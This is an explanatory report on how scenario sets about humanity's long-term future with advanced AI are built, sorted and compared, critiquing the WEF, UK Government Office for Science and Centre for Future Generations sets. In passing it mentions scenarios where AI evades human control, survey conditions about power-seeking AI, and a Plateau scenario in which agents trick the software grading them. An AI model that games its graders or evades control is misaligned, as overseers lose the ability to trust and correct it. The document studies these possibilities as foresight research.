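# Scenario sets for humanity's future with advanced AI: how they are built, sorted and compared

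## What scenario sets are and how they differ from forecasts

Governments, companies and researchers who have to plan for a future they cannot predict often describe several possible futures instead of one. A scenario is a coherent account of one such future and the path to it, not a prediction that it will happen. A scenario set is a group of scenarios designed together so that their differences cover the main uncertainties. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use these sets to think about how people and very capable machines might live together in the long run.

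A taxonomy sorts futures into classes by stated criteria. It need not include an account of how any of them would come about. An end state is the lasting arrangement between humans and AI that a scenario leads to, such as a world in which people have permanently given up building stronger systems. Scenarios can reach the same end state through very different events. In this example, the cause could be a treaty or a disaster that frightened everyone.

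Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, concluded that planners mostly agree on what a scenario is, despite decades of complaints that they don't. They searched the planning literature since 1967 for statements beginning "a scenario is" or "scenarios are", found 405, kept the 77 that amounted to definitions, and combined the most common words into a single definition. It describes scenarios as possible and plausible stories about the future and forces largely outside the user's control, which come in sets whose members differ in meaningful ways. The conclusion may overstate the agreement a little, since the sample leans towards one school of planning and a word count cannot show that two authors mean the same thing by "plausible". Planners also still disagree about whether a scenario is a sequence of events leading to a future state or the future state itself, a disagreement that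 goes back to the method's early history.

### From nuclear war to oil

The method began with Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that advised the military. According to the magazine strategy+business, Kahn started telling brief stories in the late 1940s about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. The name "scenario" was a theatre term that Hollywood had adopted and, by then, replaced with "screenplay". Kahn reportedly liked the old word because it emphasised storytelling rather than forecasting.

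In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) defined a scenario as an attempt to describe a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so analysts had almost no real cases to study. Kahn proposed invented cases as a partial substitute. He also thought that writing out the details forced analysts to face problems they could skip when reasoning abstractly. Some critics objected that scenarios could be unrealistic enough to mislead. Kahn answered that the scenario "is not used as a predictive device" and that critics could hardly be certain about a reality nobody yet knew. This answer is fair, but it would also protect a bad scenario from any criticism. Kahn partly recognized this, and told critics to challenge particular scenarios rather than the method.

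Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought the technique into business. In 1967, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland of Shell joined an experimental exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute, his research centre. The exercise produced two scenarios, one of free trade and steady growth and one of rising tension, protectionism and state control. At the time, Shell used a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes the scenario work that replaced it. In September 1972 his team showed top management two families of futures. In one, enough oil somehow became available. In the other, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when the producing countries were due to renegotiate prices. The actual disruption came earlier, in the autumn of 1973.

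Shell's planners had thus foreseen the event but got its date wrong. Wack acknowledges that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios in the months after the presentations. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the company's scenario archives, treats a good part of the success story as a myth that grew up in the management literature. According to this history, Shell also used scenarios to promote a picture of an oil market without limits, at a time when producing countries and environmentalists were stressing that oil would run out. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can use scenarios both to prepare itself and to persuade others. This is a reason to ask who built a scenario set and for whom.

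The word "scenario" changed meaning when businesses adopted it. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, credits the change to Wack and to Ian Wilson, who did similar work at General Electric. Kahn had used the word for a sequence of events, while Wack and Wilson used it for alternative future states, regardless of the steps leading to them. The word now covers both, and many AI scenarios describe a path as well as an end state. Wilson's team also attached rough probabilities to its futures, which Wack's team did not do.

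### Scenarios and probabilities

A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is, such as a 30 per cent chance that a particular AI capability will arrive by a particular date. A single outcome is little evidence of whether the forecaster is accurate, but anyone can check many forecasts together. About three in ten of the events rated at 30 per cent should have occurred. A scenario can't be scored this way because it isn't a claim that the events it describes will happen.

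Wack argued against relying on forecasts because they fail at turning points, when they matter most. A forecaster who assumes that tomorrow will resemble today is usually right, and so builds up a good record before failing. In the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982. It shrank by 1.8 per cent. Wack did not think better forecasting would solve this problem, and wanted planners to make uncertainty part of their reasoning.

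There is also a mathematical reason to keep the two apart. For any events A and B, the probability that both occur is never greater than the probability of A alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Adding detail therefore can't make a story more likely, even though it tends to make the story more convincing. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A detailed scenario about AI may have far more than ten steps.

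Shell's planners applied this arithmetic to a 1972 scenario in which oil stayed plentiful. They nicknamed it "three miracles" because it needed so much luck. The company's exploration staff gave a 30 per cent chance of finding the necessary reserves in any single oil province, but only a very small chance of finding them in all provinces at once. (With just three provinces and independent odds, the chance would be 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent.) The scenario would have been worthless as a forecast, but the planners kept it because it showed managers how much their existing plans depended on luck.

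Scenario work still involves some prediction. Wack separated what is uncertain from what is "predetermined", meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. After heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, for example, anyone can predict that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later and at Benares two days after that. A careful planner keeps such elements the same in every scenario of a set and varies the critical uncertainties, which are the variables that matter greatly to the outcome and whose future value is unknown.

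Adding probabilities to a finished scenario set is hard because they can sum to one only if the scenarios exclude each other and together cover every outcome, and few sets meet either condition. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures for policymakers, warns that the real future will mix elements of all five and may pass from one into another. It gives no likelihoods, on the ground that more data or calculation cannot resolve deep uncertainty. That reasoning is more convincing for how nations will behave towards each other in a crisis over AI, which may well be impossible to calculate, than for the growth of AI capability, which researchers measure every few months. A minister who must divide a budget between preparing for slow progress and preparing for very fast progress will also weigh the likelihood of each anyway, even if only informally.

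### Possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures

Planners often draw the future as a cone that starts at the present and widens with time. In the Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit*, a line through the middle of the cone shows what happens if current trends continue, and other plausible futures fan out around it. The foresight scholar Joseph Voros divides the cone into classes. Voros (2017) writes in *The Futures Cone, use and history* that he first used an early version in 2000.

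Davies (2023) reproduces Voros's definitions. Possible futures might happen, perhaps through knowledge nobody has yet; Voros's example is the warp drive. Plausible futures could happen given what people now understand of physical laws and social processes. Probable futures are likely to happen, usually because current trends point that way. Every probable future is also plausible, and every plausible future is also possible. A thinking machine that runs on undiscovered physics is at most possible. A machine that outperforms people at nearly all mental work is plausible. A future in which next year's models handle longer tasks than this year's is probable.

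Preferred futures are the ones people want. They can fall into any of the other classes, because a person may want an unlikely future and dread the one that trends suggest.

The borders also move over time. Utrecht University's *Around the future in eighty worlds* repeats Voros's example of the Moon landing, which people once thought preposterous but which became possible, then plausible and finally a plan. Kahn valued plausibility because decision-makers ignore stories they cannot believe, but he warned against considering only the most plausible cases. He wrote that many real sequences of events seem plausible now only because they occurred. His warning is relevant to AI because a scenario set limited to what its authors find plausible today leaves out developments that would surprise them.

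### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by what the user needs to know. Predictive scenarios answer "What will happen?", exploratory ones "What can happen?", and normative ones "How can a specific target be reached?" The types correspond roughly to probable, possible and preferable futures, and one study may contain more than one type. Börjeson and colleagues count forecasts as scenarios because many practitioners do, though they acknowledge that Kahn would not have. Under the narrower definition at the start of this section, a forecast becomes a scenario only when its author stops claiming it will come true.

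Projections of AI progress are an example of the predictive type. METR, an independent evaluator, tracks the length of tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes about half the time. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. The Government Office for Science cites a figure of 12 hours for February 2026. By November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with the figure doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend continued for a year, the figure would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Predictive work also includes what-if variants. For example, if each doubling took twice as long, the figure would reach about 86 hours after the same year.

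The five British scenarios are exploratory. They assume no intervention by the UK government, so that officials can test their own policies against each future. Planners call such scenarios external, because the forces in them are beyond the user's control. *AI 2027*, a detailed story with two alternative endings that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, falls between predictive and exploratory scenarios.

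Normative scenarios start from the goal. Guivarch notes that Gaston Berger was developing them in France while Kahn worked at RAND. *Inventing the Future* (2015), by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, is an AI-related example. Its goal is a society that no longer depends on paid work, and the steps include full automation, a shorter working week and a basic income for everyone. Readers who mistake a normative scenario for a predictive one will think its author naive. Mistaking a predictive scenario for a normative one is probably worse, because readers will think the author wants the outcome the scenario warns about.

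### Why people apply the method to AI

Long-range questions about AI resemble Kahn's problem with nuclear war. Nobody has lived alongside superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, or seen a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. There are therefore no past cases to show whether a takeoff would last days or decades. Much also depends on alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Engineers can test alignment in present systems, but it is unclear how far the results will apply to much stronger ones.

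*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) finds that expert predictions about AI tend to fare poorly, and attributes this to biases, partial perspectives, trends that change or end, and unnoticed feedback. Surveys record what experts believe but not why, and the estimates may all be wrong in the same way. Open disagreement among experts can leave an audience unable to act, which interested parties can exploit. Scenario sets avoid part of this problem because people who disagree about the odds can still work through the same futures. However, they do not make people less biased, and a panel that shares a blind spot will build it into every scenario.

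The other reason to use scenario sets is that the stakes are high. The Government Office for Science lists both serious, potentially existential harms and large gains in health, science and income, and a government has to prepare before it knows which it will get. High stakes also draw people's attention to the extremes of utopia and catastrophe, a tendency Avin calls "the half pipe of doom", borrowing the biologist Drew Endy's phrase. A good set therefore includes outcomes between those extremes.

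Three broad families cover much of that ground and some of both extremes. In symbiosis, humans and highly capable AI each do better because of the other. In containment, people deliberately keep the capability, number or reach of AI systems below what is technically possible. In breakaway growth, AI capability or AI-run production feeds on itself and grows faster than people can steer it. Planners have no standard scheme built on these three, and such futures go by many other names. The British set's "Augmented Growth", in which people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms, has much in common with symbiosis, and its "Take-Off" is close to breakaway growth. Which family a future belongs to depends on tests such as who keeps control, and the answer may change over time. For example, people might contain AI for twenty years and then, with better alignment, let it grow into a partner.

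## Building scenarios by combining a few uncertain variables

Planners usually begin a scenario set by listing drivers, the things that might shape the future they care about. For AI, the list could include the speed of technical progress, the number of leading companies and the state of relations between the United States and China. The planners keep the drivers that are both important and uncertain, decide which values each could take, and combine the values. They discard the combinations that make no sense and write up some or all of the rest as scenarios.

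Because the combining is mechanical, it can produce futures that the planners would not have thought of. But n variables with two values each give 2ⁿ combinations, which is 4 for two variables, 32 for five and 512 for nine. Nobody can plan for 512 futures, so planners must either use very few variables or discard most of the combinations. Their choice of variables also determines which kinds of future can appear. For example, a set can include containment only if its variables allow for people holding AI back.

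### Two axes and four futures

The version with two variables is called the two-axis, or 2×2, matrix. Pierre Wack created it in the 1970s, and later books by Schwartz and Van der Heijden made it popular, according to *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop and Hines, 2007). Bishop and Hines call the technique excellent but regret that most practitioners don't know it is only one of more than two dozen scenario techniques.

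*N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, taken from a 2011 guide by Wright and Cairns. A group agrees on the issue and the period, lists the driving forces and sorts them into clusters. For each cluster, it defines two extreme but plausible outcomes. It then charts the clusters by impact and uncertainty. The two that rank highest on both become the axes, and their extreme outcomes define four quadrants. Smaller groups write a story for each quadrant, including the main events, their order, and who does what and why.

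The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), developed with chief strategy officers from large companies, uses two axes to describe four futures for the world in 2030. "AI advancement" is the pace and scale of progress in what AI can do, and "workforce readiness" is how many workers have the skills for an economy built around AI. The axes follow concerns that chief strategy officers raised in a survey, where 72 per cent named the commercialisation of AI and other new technologies among the trends with the most impact over the next five years, and 24 per cent named talent shortages and changes in the workforce.

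| | Widespread readiness | Limited readiness |
|---|---|---|
| **Exponential AI advancement** | Supercharged Progress: many jobs vanish, new ones grow fast and productivity soars | The Age of Displacement: firms automate faster than people can retrain, and unemployment jumps |
| **Incremental AI advancement** | Co-Pilot Economy: people and AI work in teams, with little mass automation | Stalled Progress: gains are patchy and go to firms and regions with AI expertise |

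The layout is easy to remember and use. An employer can compare the two futures in the top row to see what a prepared workforce might be worth if AI advances quickly, then do the same in the bottom row for slow progress.

The scenarios are harder to compare than they look because they also differ in details that the axes don't determine. In Supercharged Progress, competition from open-source models keeps AI agents cheap. In the Co-Pilot Economy, some countries invested early in AI governance, and the World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs*, a shorter account of the same set, adds that an "AI bubble" has burst. In one of the two scenarios where AI advances quickly, regulation lags behind. In the other, some governments try to restrict mass deployment, but competition makes the restrictions untenable. The set therefore has no scenario in which AI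 advances quickly and regulators keep up, although the axis definitions allow one.

The scenarios also leave out containment, because neither axis allows for people deciding to stop or cap the technology. The Co-Pilot Economy does resemble symbiosis, and Supercharged Progress has some features of breakaway growth. There is no axis for alignment either. These omissions are reasonable in a paper written to help companies plan their hiring, but they would be serious for a reader who took the four quadrants as a map of where AI could lead.

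Roth and colleagues trace the problem to the way planners label their axes. They want each axis to be a "true distinction", whose two sides exclude each other and together cover every case. In their example, a published matrix on digital technology, one axis runs from laissez-faire policy to active, state-led policy, and the other contrasts two styles of management. Because a government could follow neither policy, Roth and colleagues turn each end of each axis into a separate yes-or-no question. The four questions give 16 combinations, compared with four in the original matrix.

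The same test reveals two gaps in the Forum's set. The matrix has no quadrant for progress that is neither exponential nor incremental because it has stopped, or for progress that is both. The second case might mean explosive progress in software and slow progress in nursing, which is fairly close to how AI has developed so far. Roth and colleagues conclude that standard scenario planning systematically leaves out potentially critical scenarios. Any short set does this, but the matrix is riskier because four filled quadrants look like complete coverage, so readers have no reason to ask what is missing.

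The standard procedure gives little help to planners who think a third variable matters. Wright and Cairns bring in a third factor only if the team finds one of the four combinations implausible. An implausible combination suggests that the two axes depend on each other, so the team merges them into one and uses the third factor as the second axis. The Supercharged Progress scenario comes close to meeting this condition. Fast progress makes skills obsolete sooner, so the Forum has to assume a radical redesign of education and training by 2030 for workers to keep up.

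Planners also agree less about the method than its popularity suggests. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* contrasts two interpretations of the matrix among planners of the same school, so two scenario sets with the same layout may have been meant differently.

### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis allows more variables. Planners list the possible values of each variable, form every combination and discard those that are inconsistent. In this last step, called cross-consistency assessment, they check whether each pair of values could hold in the same world and discard every combination containing a pair that could not. With five yes-or-no variables, one impossible pair removes 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three variables can take 2³ sets of values.

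Checking pairs of values instead of whole combinations saves a lot of work when the variables have many values. Six variables with five values each have 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. They form 15 pairs of variables, each with 25 pairs of values, so a team needs to make only 375 judgements.

Checking only pairs of values saves work, but it misses contradictions that appear only when three values are combined. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol share a car with two seats. Any two of them can travel together, so a check of pairs finds no problem, but all three cannot. A careful team therefore also checks some triplets.

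### The British sets of 2023 and 2026

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 by combining morphological analysis with expert workshops. It consulted more than 70 experts, and it worked quickly because the results were to inform the AI Safety Summit that November. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) explains the steps.

The team identified 27 smaller uncertainties and grouped them into five critical ones: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics. It treated some other developments, such as further improvement in the best models over the next few years, as more or less settled and assumed them in every scenario. Wack had handled his "predetermined" elements the same way.

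Each critical uncertainty then became an axis with two extreme outcomes for 2030. At the low end of the capability axis, AI improves gradually and only responds to requests under human oversight. At the high end, AI is an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. It acts without human input, sets its own goals and improves itself.

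Five axes with two possible outcomes each gave 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted, and the five winners were published. The voters were choosing scenarios that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting", which is a different standard from likelihood or even coherence.

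The team also excluded any future that was largely benign. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action, which the British scenarios deliberately leave out. Excluding benign futures makes sense for testing policies, but it means the number of gloomy scenarios in the set is not evidence of how likely a gloomy future is.

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published an updated set. It split labour displacement from adoption, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what happens to their jobs, and so arrived at six critical uncertainties. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on all six. The ends of the scales are the limits of what the team finds plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. (The scales have also moved with events since 2023, so old and new scores are not directly comparable.)

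AI progress slows in two of the five new scenarios (Slow Burn and Open Frontier), continues at its present pace in two (Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy) and accelerates sharply in one (Take-Off). Augmented Growth and Take-Off score as follows:

| Critical uncertainty | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 5 | Augmented Growth | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI struggles with long, open-ended tasks | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities | 3 | 5 |
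| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the best AI | Many compete, and everyone can afford the best AI | 3 | 2 |
| Security | AI often evades control, and misuse is severe | AI acts as intended, and harm is rarer and milder | 5 | 1 |
| Adoption | Use is regular but concentrated in some tasks and sectors | AI is embedded in business and daily life | 4 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | AI mainly supports workers | AI mainly replaces workers | 2 | 5 |
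| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict | Rivals still agree on shared standards | 5 | 1 |

A high score such as 5 is desirable for security but not for labour displacement. The two scenarios, one close to symbiosis and the other close to breakaway growth, have the same score for adoption, so people use AI about equally widely in both. They differ most in security and cooperation.

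The scores are rough judgements. Slow Burn, for example, gets a 3 for access in the scenario itself and a 2 in an annex. For the new set, the team revised four earlier scenarios and added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. It did not derive the set from all 15,625 possible combinations.

Capability takes only the values 1, 3 and 5 in the five scenarios, and only Take-Off has a 5. Take-Off also has the lowest score for security, so no scenario combines the highest capability with people staying in control. GO-Science pairs the two scores because safety measures tend to lag behind capability. But an official who reads only these five scenarios could easily conclude from this one example that very fast progress always ends in loss of control.

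### The Centre for Future Generations: 512 combinations and ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published a set in July 2025 that shows far more of its working. There are five core scenarios with two endings each:

- Plateau ends in A Bright Winter or Decentralised Mayhem.
- Big AI ends in The Agent Economy or Silicon Blackmail.
- Diplomacy ends in Licensed Utopia or Unstable Pause.
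- Arms Race ends in Hot War or Multipolar World.
- Take-off ends in The Cognitive Revolution or Loss of Control.

The team started with 25 variables, which it called parameters, though its tables list only 22. It chose them for decision relevance, meaning that a change in one would alter major decisions, such as where to direct billions in AI investment. It then cut the list to nine by causal independence. It dropped ten of the listed parameters, including public backlash and a global recession, because they were too far "upstream", affecting the outcome mainly through other parameters. It dropped three more because they were "downstream", or mostly consequences of other parameters. One of these was job loss, which GO-Science later made one of its own critical uncertainties. Both choices are defensible, because the Centre focused mainly on how AI is developed and governed, while GO-Science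 was writing for every government department.

Each of the nine core parameters is either 1 (it happens) or 0 (it doesn't).

| Parameter | Condition for a value of 1 |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably do well-defined mental tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research and development (R&D) | AI agents can make the whole process at least three times faster |
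| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools are enough to prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI aligned with its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
| Narrow US lead over China | The top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
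| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model whose training took more than 10²⁷ computing operations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched huge projects to beat the other to a decisive advantage |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agree to binding limits on AI development |

Nine parameters with two values each give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The Centre went through pairs and triplets of values and published four rules for discarding combinations. It did not report how many combinations remained, but the rules are precise enough to calculate the number.

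Two of the rules concern automated R&D. One discards worlds with neither automated R&D nor scalable alignment, because alignment matters less when AI is less capable. The other discards worlds where the rivalry escalates without automated R&D, because governments would probably not race for a technology that lacked exponential gains. Of the eight combinations of automated R&D, alignment and rivalry, five survive these rules: all four with automated R&D, and the one without it where alignment is solved and the rivalry does not escalate.

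Another rule discards worlds that have a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead but no safety agreement. This removes one of the eight combinations of those three parameters and leaves 7. The last rule links open-weight models to guardrails and removes one combination of four, which leaves 3. No rule mentions economically useful agents, so that parameter keeps both its values. Since no rule connects one of these groups to another, the numbers can be multiplied:

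5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210

The four rules therefore remove 302 of the 512 combinations, or about 59 per cent. The Centre used judgement to reduce the remaining 210 to about ten narratives, each representing about 21 combinations on average.

#### Checking the rules

The rule on open-weight models does not match the Centre's explanation of it. The Centre writes that it left out worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. It did so to keep the set manageable and because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such worlds are unlikely. But the notation beside this explanation discards worlds where open-weight models are 1 and guardrails are 0. A 0 for guardrails means the safeguards fail, so the notation removes worlds with misuse and keeps the ones the Centre meant to leave out.

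Both versions remove one combination in four, so the total is 210 either way, but the remaining combinations differ. Powerful open-weight models exist in 70 of the 210, and in all 70 the guardrails fail if the explanation is right and work if the notation is right.

The finished scenarios, told in full in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), suggest that the explanation is right and the notation is a slip. In Decentralised Mayhem, a company releases a powerful open-weight model with protection against malicious changes. A research collective breaks the protection, uncensored versions spread, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The notation would have excluded this ending. The parameter's definition may have added to the confusion, since it covers safeguards in closed models and biological design tools, and neither of the parameter's values really describes the misuse of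 open models.

The front-runner rule has a similar flaw. The table of parameters defines a narrow US lead as less than a year, but the explanation of the rule defines it as at least a year. The rule only makes sense with the table's definition, because an American company that is a year ahead of everyone cannot be less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival. Even then, a literal reading of the rule excludes every future in which China has a clear lead and there is no safety agreement, because if the top American developer is behind, it is also less than a year ahead. The Centre doesn't discuss this exclusion.

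The alignment rule also has an odd result. It keeps worlds without automated R&D only if scalable alignment has been solved, yet in Plateau, where progress stalls, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. The Centre evidently meant that alignment makes little difference in such worlds, and merging the two alignment values would have been tidier than deleting one.

At least one doubtful pair of values passes all four rules. In 84 of the 210 combinations, AI agents can triple the speed of AI research but cannot reliably do routine office tasks of more than five steps. That might be possible if the agents were extremely specialised, but it seems stranger than some of the combinations the Centre discarded. A rule against this pair would reduce the total to 126.

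These points do little to weaken the finished scenarios, which people wrote and revised by hand, but they do show that the scenarios did not follow from the rules alone.

#### From 210 combinations to five stories

The Centre for Future Generations turned the surviving combinations into narratives by looking for situations it considered "must-haves", such as an escalating contest between the United States and China. The team defined the typical case of this contest by automated R&D, a narrow American lead and no safety agreement. Under the four rules, 24 combinations fit that description. The team gave a variation in another parameter, such as open-weight models or alignment, its own scenario only if the change would matter to a decision-maker.

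The team wrote the drafts year by year and found that several began in much the same way, so it gave these the same opening up to the event that separated them. In Plateau, this event is a huge training run in 2027. The resulting system disappoints in A Bright Winter and succeeds in Decentralised Mayhem.

Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some reviewers thought a long, tense standoff was also possible, so the Arms Race scenario now has an ending for each. The nine parameters had not produced this distinction because none of them covers whether a war breaks out.

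The Centre for Future Generations chose morphological analysis because the method can handle more than two dimensions, but it presents the results in two. *The future of AI*, the study's main page, sorts the scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised. Özcan and colleagues use similar axes and acknowledge that they are "not precisely defined". Two axes give only four combinations, so the five scenarios cannot each have their own. The Diplomacy scenario, the closest of the five to containment, depends on governments working together to slow and control AI. Neither axis measures that, so a team that had started from these two axes could easily have missed the scenario.

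### Dependence, degrees and plausibility

Combining variables works best when they are independent, so that knowing the value of one does little to predict the value of another. The Government Office for Science asks for independence in its glossary, but an annex to the same document lists many ways in which its six uncertainties affect each other. For example, more capable AI tends to be less secure, and more secure AI tends to be more widely adopted. The Centre selected its nine parameters to be as independent as possible, but they are also connected. It justifies including open-weight models partly because they make large-scale misuse much more likely, and another parameter covers misuse.

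Some dependence between variables is unavoidable here, and cross-consistency assessment exists to deal with it. But the check only classifies pairs of values as possible or impossible, so it treats a pair that would occur together once in a hundred cases the same as a pair that would nearly always occur together. The GO-Science scenarios mostly assume that more capable AI will be more widely adopted. GO-Science acknowledges that law, culture or restricted access could keep adoption low even if capability were high, but none of its five scenarios describes that world.

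The direction of an effect can also change over time. According to the GO-Science annex, poor cooperation between countries makes AI less secure, but poor security could push countries to cooperate. The Augmented Growth scenario relies on the second effect, since dangerous incidents lead to better safety research and international standards. By 2030 the scenario has top scores for security and cooperation, but those scores don't show that a dangerous period came first. A combination of values describes an end state, so scenario writers also have to explain how the world gets there.

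Yes-or-no values cause a different problem, because they hide differences of degree. In the Centre's Big AI scenario, agents speed up AI research by 50 per cent, which is below the threefold threshold, so the parameter is 0, the same as if they had not helped at all. A threefold and a thousandfold increase would both count as 1, though the difference between them may well decide whether people can still steer the process, and so whether breakaway growth follows.

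GO-Science admits that the two-ended axes of its 2023 set were "an unrealistically binary simplification", but says it needed them to reach a manageable number of scenarios. The team then restored the detail. The Centre also restored some detail by estimating how fast the computing power used in the largest training runs would grow in each scenario. The starting rates range from 2.5-fold a year in Plateau to 3.5-fold in Take-off.

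This defence works only for the scenarios that were kept. Some of the discarded ones may have looked absurd only because their values were extreme. The Centre ruled out an escalating rivalry without automated R&D as unrealistic. The British Open Frontier scenario comes close to that combination, with a 1 for capability and a 2 for cooperation. In it, AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it, while state cyberattacks, export controls and a conflict in East Asia keep tensions high. The British team included this scenario in its final five, although it looks much like the rivalry the Centre excluded. The two teams define rivalry differently, so their choices don't flatly contradict each other.

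That disagreement shows how much depends on who judges plausibility. GO-Science counted a scenario as plausible if the experts it spoke to generally felt that it could happen. The Centre relied on internal discussion and its 20 reviewers, and deliberately excluded people with direct ties to industry. This protected the set from commercial interests but also kept out the people who know most about unreleased systems. Two people, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, advised both the Centre and the British team of 2026, so agreement between the sets is not entirely independent evidence. Kilian and co-authors have tried to include a wider range of judgments by using a survey in their own morphological analysis.

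The Centre for Future Generations responds to such criticism by acknowledging that people differ on what is plausible and relevant. It calls its approach pragmatic, says that others may not be able to apply it elsewhere, and presents its account as a transparent record of how the team combined formal tools with expert judgement. It also points out that foresight for technology policy has no standard framework.

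This answer works well for a set meant to test policies. A policy that fails in a coherent scenario has a weakness worth knowing about, however the authors arrived at the scenario. The transparency is also valuable, because outsiders could not have found the slip in the open-weight rule if the Centre hadn't published its rules. The answer is weaker when authors draw conclusions about what is likely. One of the study's main takeaways is that AI futures without disruption are improbable. The scenarios can't support this claim, because the Centre chose them partly to be thought-provoking. The claim has to rest on the Centre's separate argument that existing AI can already change work and culture.

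## Building scenarios from expert scores and cross-impact tables

People chose the final scenarios in the British set and the Centre for Future Generations' set by voting or discussion. Other researchers collect numerical scores from experts and use a calculation to choose which combinations become scenarios. Outsiders can repeat the calculation, and the researchers can't easily skew it towards a scenario they favour. But the scenarios then depend on whether the calculation measures what the researchers think it does.

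### A survey that produced four futures

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, appear to have been the first to build scenarios of AI risk this way. All three worked at the National Intelligence University in the United States. They chose 14 variables ("dimensions"), such as the speed of takeoff and the region where advanced AI first appears. Each dimension had three or four possible values ("conditions"). Taking one condition from each dimension gives 15,116,544 combinations.

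Nobody could judge that many, so the team asked people to rate each condition separately, once for likelihood and once for its impact on society and security. They recruited at universities, AI companies (including DeepMind and OpenAI), defence and intelligence bodies, and online forums about alignment. They received 79 completed surveys on likelihood but 42 on impact, which many experts found hard to judge. Kilian conceded in the online call for respondents, *AI Alternative Futures*, that the impact questions were vague, and called the survey "rather ambiguous" in reply to a comment there.

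The scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher impact score means a greater danger. These are some of the averages:

| Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, within minutes to days | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| AI arms race between countries | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| AI systems that seek power | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Advanced AI in under 20 years | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Advanced AI in 20 to 40 years | 0.59 | 0.66 |
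| Advanced AI in over 40 years | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| AI stays about as capable as in 2022 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Slow takeoff, over decades | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| First developed in the US, Europe or close allies | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| International cooperation | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Next, the team paired the conditions and gave each pair the average of its two impact scores and the average of its two likelihood scores. This produced 1,120 scored pairs, which they sorted with k-means clustering. In this standard algorithm, the user picks the number of groups and the computer places that many centre points among the data. It assigns every item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Kilian and colleagues used four groups and wrote a future for each:

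- **Balancing Act:** Countries turn inward, the big AI companies lose their lead, and advanced AI arrives only after about 2062.
- **Accelerating Change:** Technology giants gain power at the expense of governments, and AI changes society faster than institutions can adapt. Advanced AI arrives between about 2042 and 2062.
- **Shadow Intelligent Networks:** General intelligence develops across a network of many communicating systems, also between about 2042 and 2062.
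- **Emergence:** During an arms race, a secretive programme outside the West sets off a fast takeoff before 2042.

Emergence is close to breakaway growth. None of the four scenarios is a future of containment, although the dimensions included strong international governance. AI develops slowly in Balancing Act, but nobody has decided to hold it back.

### What an average of two scores can mean

In the study's example, human-level AI has a likelihood score of 0.51, and a competitive takeoff, in which governments and companies race towards rapid but continuous progress, has 0.55. The pair therefore gets 0.53. If these scores were probabilities, 0.53 would be impossible, because the chance of both cannot exceed 0.51. The chance of both would be about 0.28 (0.51 × 0.55) if the two were independent, and could be as low as 0.06 if they tended to exclude each other.

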